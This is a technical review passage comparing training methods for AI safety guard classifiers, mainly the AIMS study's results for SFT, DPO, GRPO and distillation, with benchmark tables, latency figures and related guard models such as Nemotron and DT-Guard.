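Reinforcement learning didn't help here. Even the best GRPO run, which started from the guard trained on 5,000 examples, lowered average F1 by 1.1 points. GSPR had gained from GRPO after SFT on far fewer examples, so Nvidia's guard may have had less left to learn.

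### Nemotron 3.5, with reasoning on or off

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a guard for text and images in 12 languages, fine-tuned with LoRA from the same small Gemma model. The guard applies the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy unless the developer supplies another policy, and a setting turns its reasoning on or off. Two larger Qwen models generated the reasoning in its training data. For the guard's predecessor, Nvidia recommends leaving reasoning off for standard categories and turning it on for complex or new policies (*Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*).

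In the model card's example, a user asks which supplements might lower their cholesterol. The guard's default policy would classify this question as unsafe, but the supplied policy allows general questions about health and diet, so the guard answers "safe". It reaches that answer in a few sentences of reasoning, then reasons for longer about whether to include a line on the chatbot's reply, although the example contains no reply.

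The scores on custom policies don't clearly support turning the reasoning on.

| Policy | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Financial advice | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tax advice | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Game development | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Arabic lessons | 1.00 | 1.00 |
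| Film production | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The first four policies come from DynaGuardrail and the other five from CoSA. Reasoning improved results considerably on the game developer's policy and worsened them even more on the film producer's, though both policies relax the usual rules. The simple average is about 0.85 in either mode, much as in the earlier experiment with Gemma. A service that writes its own policy would have to label some of its own content and test both modes.

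## An experiment comparing four training methods on shared data

The guards in earlier sections differ in their starting models, data and labels, so their scores are weak evidence about the training methods. In June 2026, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues published a more direct comparison, *Paved with True Intents*. They had people write down what the user wanted in each of 1,275 difficult prompts. They used this data set, called AIMS, to train models with SFT, DPO, GRPO and distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one.

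Most of the experiments used the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The scores below are F1 averaged over the prompts of five public benchmarks: the WildGuard test set, XSTest, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set.

| Training of Llama 3.1 | Started from | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.749 |
| SFT | Chat model | 0.792 |
| DPO against wrong labels, selected run | SFT model | 0.812 |
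| DPO against wrong intents, selected run | SFT model | 0.809 |
| Distillation | Chat model | 0.820 |
| GRPO, label reward | Chat model | 0.818 |
| GRPO, label and intent reward | Chat model | 0.836 |
| GRPO, label and intent reward | SFT model | 0.826 |

GRPO did best, but the rows differ in more than the training method, and each DPO score comes from one run selected from ten.

### Choosing and labelling the prompts

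The prompts come from WildGuard's training data. The team trained three small encoders on a tenth of it and used them to estimate the probability that each remaining prompt was harmful. Prompts with an average estimate between 0.35 and 0.65 were candidates for annotation. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, which usually means they wrap a request in fiction, role-play or a professional pretext.

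Six students who had taken courses in language processing read the prompts without seeing the original labels. They wrote a sentence on what each user wanted, leaving out any framing that disguised the request, and rated the harm on a four-point scale that the team later reduced to safe or harmful. Half of the annotations took less than a minute. One prompt casts the model as a sharpshooter in a dystopia and then asks how to aim better in a video game. The annotator wrote that the user wanted tips on aiming in a game and labelled the prompt safe. A request for an insult about someone's hairy back counted as harmful.

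The team kept 1,724 annotations and set aside a tenth for validation and another tenth for testing. That left only about 930 distinct prompts for training.

The students' labels matched WildGuard's for 72.5% of prompts. The remaining 27.5% is not a reliable estimate of WildGuard's overall error rate, partly because the encoders had learned from WildGuard's labels, so the prompts that confused them probably include an unusually large share of the labelling errors. The students also disagreed with each other. On the 225 prompts that more than one student had labelled, their kappa was 0.55, the same as for WildGuard's own prompt labels. This implies agreement of roughly 78%, not much higher than their agreement with WildGuard.

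Ferrao and colleagues also tested whether the new labels were better for training by running the same distillation three times on the same prompts. Average F1 was 0.800 with WildGuard's labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and intents. Each gain is about as large as the variation between repeated DPO runs, so the evidence for either gain is weak.

### What a written intent adds to SFT

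The SFT target consists of the human-written intent $i$ followed by the label $y$, so the loss for a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(i \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, i).$$

For comparison, the team also trained Llama on the labels alone. The scores are average F1 on two validation sets: the training half of ToxicChat and the validation split of Aegis 2.0.

| Output | Before training | After SFT |
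|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.631 | 0.668 |
| Intent, then label | 0.670 | 0.750 |

Asking the model for an intent helped even before training, and SFT then improved results about twice as much with intents as without. Na, however, had found no benefit from including reasoning in the targets when training on GuardReasoner's data. This may be because GuardReasoner had nearly 100 times as many examples. With only about 1,400 training annotations, the labels alone give the model very little to learn from, and a typical intent adds 11 words. Another difference is that people wrote these intents from the prompts, whereas GPT-4o wrote GuardReasoner's traces to fit labels it already had.

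The benefit of SFT depended on the starting model. On the five benchmarks, SFT raised average F1 by 0.043 for Llama but by only 0.006, from 0.802 to 0.808, for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### Two kinds of rejected output in DPO

DPO training started from the SFT model and used the human-written intent and label as the preferred output. To find outputs to reject, the team sampled ten intents per prompt from the SFT model and discarded the labels sampled with them. The model then generated its most probable label for each intent, so that the label depended on the intent and not on random sampling.

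- Label-error DPO rejects intents that lead to the wrong label.
- Intent-faithfulness DPO rejects intents that lead to the right label but misstate the user's goal. A judge model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, compares each one with the human-written intent.

In one validation prompt, the user asks a "chemistry professor" to describe making an invented substance with properties like those of the poison ricin. The annotator's description of the user's intent mentioned ricin, and the label was harmful. The SFT model wrote that the user wanted to make a hypothetical substance, left out ricin and answered "safe". This is a label error. If the model had left out ricin but still answered "harmful", the error would have been an unfaithful intent.

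Rejecting the second kind of output has a drawback. For a wrong intent $\hat\imath$ with the right label $y$, the log-probability that DPO pushes down is

$$\log p_\theta(\hat\imath \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y \mid x, \hat\imath).$$

Training can lower either term. Lowering the second makes the guard less likely to give the right label after an imperfect intent, which matters because a guard that writes its own intents will produce imperfect ones. The judge was also unreliable. A human expert who checked 50 of the intents it had rejected would have kept 14.

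### How much of the DPO gain came from selecting a run

Ferrao and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times, trained one model on each set of pairs, and reported the model that did best on the validation sets. The selected models scored 0.812 and 0.809 on the benchmarks. But over all ten sets, label-error DPO averaged 0.795 ± 0.010 and intent-faithfulness DPO averaged 0.786 ± 0.013, compared with 0.792 for the SFT model they started from.

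On average, label-error DPO gained 0.003 and intent-faithfulness DPO lost 0.006. About 85% of the apparent gain from label-error DPO came from selecting a run. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest-scoring of ten runs should score about 0.810 for label-error DPO and 0.806 for intent-faithfulness DPO, close to the reported scores.

The DPO model that scored 0.812 was the best of ten, while the SFT model that scored 0.792 was the best of only six, each trained at a different learning rate. Keeping the best of ten models is a reasonable way to build a guard, but the extra attempts give DPO an advantage in this comparison. A fairer test would train ten SFT models with different random seeds and keep the best of those too.

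The validation sets are also closely related to two of the five benchmarks, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat. Each method's results look different when these two are averaged separately from the other three.

| Average F1 | Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat | Other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.734 | 0.831 |
| Label-error DPO, selected run | 0.779 | 0.835 |
| Intent-faithfulness DPO, selected run | 0.761 | 0.842 |
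| GRPO, label reward | 0.759 | 0.858 |
| GRPO, label and intent reward | 0.776 | 0.877 |

The selected label-error run improved by 0.045 on the two related benchmarks and by only 0.004 on the others. GRPO's improvements were spread over both groups.

Using both kinds of rejected output didn't help. Mixing them gave 0.794, and training first on label errors and then on unfaithful intents gave 0.804. Both scores are again for the selected runs.

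Reliable differences have also been hard to find in studies of DPO outside guard models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO over 100 runs and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found no variant with a significant advantage. The ranking of training methods also changed with model size, so a result for an 8-billion-parameter guard may not hold for a smaller or larger one.

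### GRPO with multiplied rewards

For GRPO, the model sampled 16 outputs per prompt, each with step-by-step reasoning, an intent and a label. The full reward multiplies a format reward $R_f$, a label reward $R_y$, a length reward $R_\ell$ and an intent reward $R_i$:

$$R = R_f\,R_y\,R_\ell\,R_i.$$

The format factor is 1 for a clean output, 0.5 or 0.1 if there is extra text at the end, and 0 if a program can't read the output. The label factor is 1 or 0. The length factor is 1 if the intent is between half and one and a half times as long as the human-written one, and 0.5 otherwise. The intent factor is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on whether the judge model rates the intent a good, decent or bad match. A simpler version of the reward, called the label reward, uses only the format and label factors.

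With a group of five well-formatted outputs, the two versions would give these rewards and advantages:

| Output | Label reward | Advantage | Full reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, good intent | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.64 |
| Right label, decent intent | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Right label, good intent but too long | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Right label, bad intent | 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
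| Wrong label | 0 | −2.00 | 0 | −1.19 |

The label reward encourages all four outputs with the right label equally. Under the full reward, training discourages an output with the right label but a bad intent almost as strongly as one with the wrong label.

The full reward raised average F1 from 0.818 to 0.836. Most of the gain came from XSTest (up 0.054) and ToxicChat (up 0.058), while F1 on Aegis 2.0 fell by 0.025.

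Some of the gain may come from having more prompts to learn from, rather than from the intents themselves. When all 16 outputs for a prompt have the right label and format, the model can't learn from the label reward, but the full reward usually still differs between outputs. The team didn't test a graded reward that ignored the intent.

### What the comparison can't show

The best GRPO run scored 0.836 against SFT's 0.792, but it started from the chat model, so the difference doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds to an SFT guard. When GRPO started from the SFT model, it reached 0.826. That run earned almost no reward at first because the SFT model had learned to write an intent and a label straight away, so it kept skipping the required reasoning.

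The GRPO run that started from the SFT model is the better comparison with DPO, which started from the same model. GRPO gained 0.034, and the label-error DPO runs gained 0.003 on average. Even in this comparison, only the GRPO guard writes out its reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the reasoning. GRPO also learned from outputs generated throughout training, while the DPO pairs were fixed in advance.

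For the main distillation result, the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, received the human-written label and intent for each prompt and wrote a short explanation leading to them. The student, Gemma 3, learned by SFT to reproduce the explanation, intent and label, and scored 0.822. Gemma 3 had scored 0.802 without any training, 0.053 more than Llama, so comparing its 0.822 with Llama's 0.836 would not separate the effect of the training method from that of the model.

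Distillation into Llama, using SFT on another model's reasoning, gave 0.820, practically the same as GRPO with a reward for correct labels. Selection may also have inflated the distillation result, because the team tried 48 combinations for each student, covering four teachers, three kinds of training data and four learning rates.

The distillation results are also weak evidence that intents help. Across 12 pairings of teacher and student, data with intents did best in nine and data with reasoning alone in three. Two of the three kinds of data included intents, so those two would be expected to win eight times even if the kind of data made no difference. The distilled Llama model in *AIMS*, a public collection released by Ferrao, learned from intents the teacher inferred, not from the human-written ones.

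### Which errors each method corrected

Ferrao and colleagues collected the prompts that the SFT guard got wrong in three sets and checked which of those prompts the two selected DPO guards and the best GRPO guard got right.

| | AIMS validation | WildGuard's test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT errors | 61 | 205 | 252 |
| Share of errors that were missed harm | 64% | 69% | 48% |
| Share corrected by at least one guard | 66% | 69% | 73% |
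| Corrected by GRPO alone | 3 | 18 | 19 |
| Corrected by both DPO guards but not GRPO | 5 | 19 | 27 |

On the first two sets, the SFT guard's errors were mostly missed harm, often because the intent it stated repeated the prompt's cover story, as in the ricin example. The DPO guards detected the harm behind such cover stories more often. On ToxicChat, slightly more than half of the errors were false positives, many of them triggered by alarming words. The errors that only GRPO corrected were mostly of this kind. For example, both DPO guards flagged a request in Portuguese for a program that downloads YouTube videos, and GRPO allowed it.

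The SFT guard sometimes described the user's intent correctly but still gave the wrong label. In one example, a user asked whether the model was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. The SFT and GRPO guards described the user's goal in almost the same words, but the SFT guard labelled the request harmful and the GRPO guard labelled it safe. The paper interprets such cases as evidence that GRPO ties the label more closely to the intent, but a guard that had only become more permissive would produce the same pattern.

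These counts leave out any new errors that the other guards made. On WildGuard's test, label-error DPO had the same F1 as SFT, 0.856, so it must have made roughly as many new mistakes as it corrected. The three guards all failed on around 30% of the SFT errors. In one case, they all flagged a request for "hot truth or dare tasks" that the benchmark labels safe, though people could easily disagree about that label.

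### Guards and untrained general-purpose models

The experiment also tested existing guards and general-purpose models that had no guard training and received only instructions.

| Model | Trained as a guard | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0.815 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Yes | 0.809 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Yes | 0.807 |
| WildGuard | Yes | 0.804 |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | Yes | 0.804 |
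| gpt-oss-120b | No | 0.803 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | No | 0.802 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | No | 0.749 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | Yes | 0.709 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes | 0.691 |

The first seven models are within 0.013 of each other, so guard training gives no clear advantage in accuracy over a good general-purpose model on these benchmarks. It raised gpt-oss-120b's score by only 0.004. The comparison may understate how well GPT-5.4 and Claude perform, because the team tried four prompts for most of the open general-purpose models but only one for these two. The best guards' advantage is their smaller size, since Nemotron comes close to GPT-5.4 with only 4 billion parameters.

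Average F1 also hides large differences in the kind of error. In Hu's tests, the chat version of Llama 3.1 flagged most harmless items, while OLMo 2, an open model of similar size, missed 54% of harmful ones. GPT-5.4 mini was more balanced, flagging 10% of harmless items and missing 19% of harmful ones. A version of Llama 3.1 that had learned general reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, with no guard training, flagged 17% of harmless items and missed 21% of harmful ones. Some of Llama's improvement after distillation and GRPO on AIMS might therefore come from learning to reason before answering, whatever the subject.

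The general-purpose models do even better with other kinds of input. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tests models that process several media, and two of its three highest-scoring models are general-purpose. The leader, MiMo-V2.5, scored 91.9 out of 100 and has 311 billion parameters, while the best guard scored 86.0 and has 7 billion.

The difference is much larger on records of AI agents' actions. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.842 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.831 for GPT-5.4 over six such benchmarks. WildGuard scored 0.373 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 0.282. A Qwen3 chat model of the same size scored 0.585 without any guard training. Training on conversations may have made these guards worse at recognising harm in other forms, although their fixed output formats also put them at a disadvantage.

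### Accuracy and latency

The more accurate AIMS guards take longer because they generate more text. This comparison uses the average time per prompt on one GPU that processed many prompts at once.

| Guard | Time per prompt | Tokens written | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.66 ms | 18 | 0.792 |
| Label-error DPO, selected run | 5.52 ms | 26 | 0.812 |
| WildGuard | 6.46 ms | 23 | 0.804 |
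| Nemotron, 4B | 8.20 ms | 70 | 0.809 |
| Distilled Llama 3.1 | 20.19 ms | 144 | 0.820 |
| GRPO, label and intent reward | 25.28 ms | 194 | 0.836 |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 31.63 ms | 286 | 0.804 |

At these speeds, one GPU could check about 770,000 prompts an hour with the SFT guard and 140,000 with the GRPO guard. A single user would wait longer than these averages, as with GuardReasoner's own timings.

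Ferrao and colleagues conclude that for any given speed, one of their guards is the most accurate. In the middle of the range, that conclusion depends on the DPO run they selected. An average label-error run, with an F1 of 0.795, would be faster than WildGuard and Nemotron but less accurate than both. Part of WildGuard's time goes to writing two verdicts about the chatbot's reply, which a service that checks only prompts doesn't need.

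### Later comparisons

No other team seems to have repeated the experiment by December 2026, although the data and several of the trained models are public. The closest later study, *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues at Ant Group, 2026), trained a guard with 4 billion parameters on 811,897 examples. In *DT-Guard*, each intent is one of three labels (normal, risky or attack) rather than a sentence.

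| Stage | F1, prompts | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without intents | 0.855 | 0.847 |
| SFT with intent labels | 0.863 | 0.848 |
| SFT with intent labels and some reasoning | 0.859 | 0.860 |
| More SFT on hard examples | 0.865 | 0.863 |
| DPO on hard examples | 0.886 | 0.870 |

Intent labels added far less here than the written intents did in AIMS, perhaps because a label carries less information or because the guard had far more data.

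The team chose the method for each hard example by running the guard on it three times. They used SFT for examples the guard got wrong every time, which GuardReasoner's DPO stage had discarded, and DPO for those with both right and wrong answers. This final DPO stage raised F1 on prompts by 0.021, about as much as the selected DPO run in AIMS. But the paper gives one score per stage and no repeated runs, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

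*RePolicy* compares SFT and GRPO on agents' actions. SFT raised the average F1 of the Qwen3 chat model from 0.585 to 0.870, and GRPO raised it to 0.882. GRPO's effect varied widely between benchmarks, with a gain of 0.053 on one and a loss of 0.094 on another. But the guard chose the relevant policy from a list correctly 98.5% of the time after GRPO, up from 94.4% after SFT.
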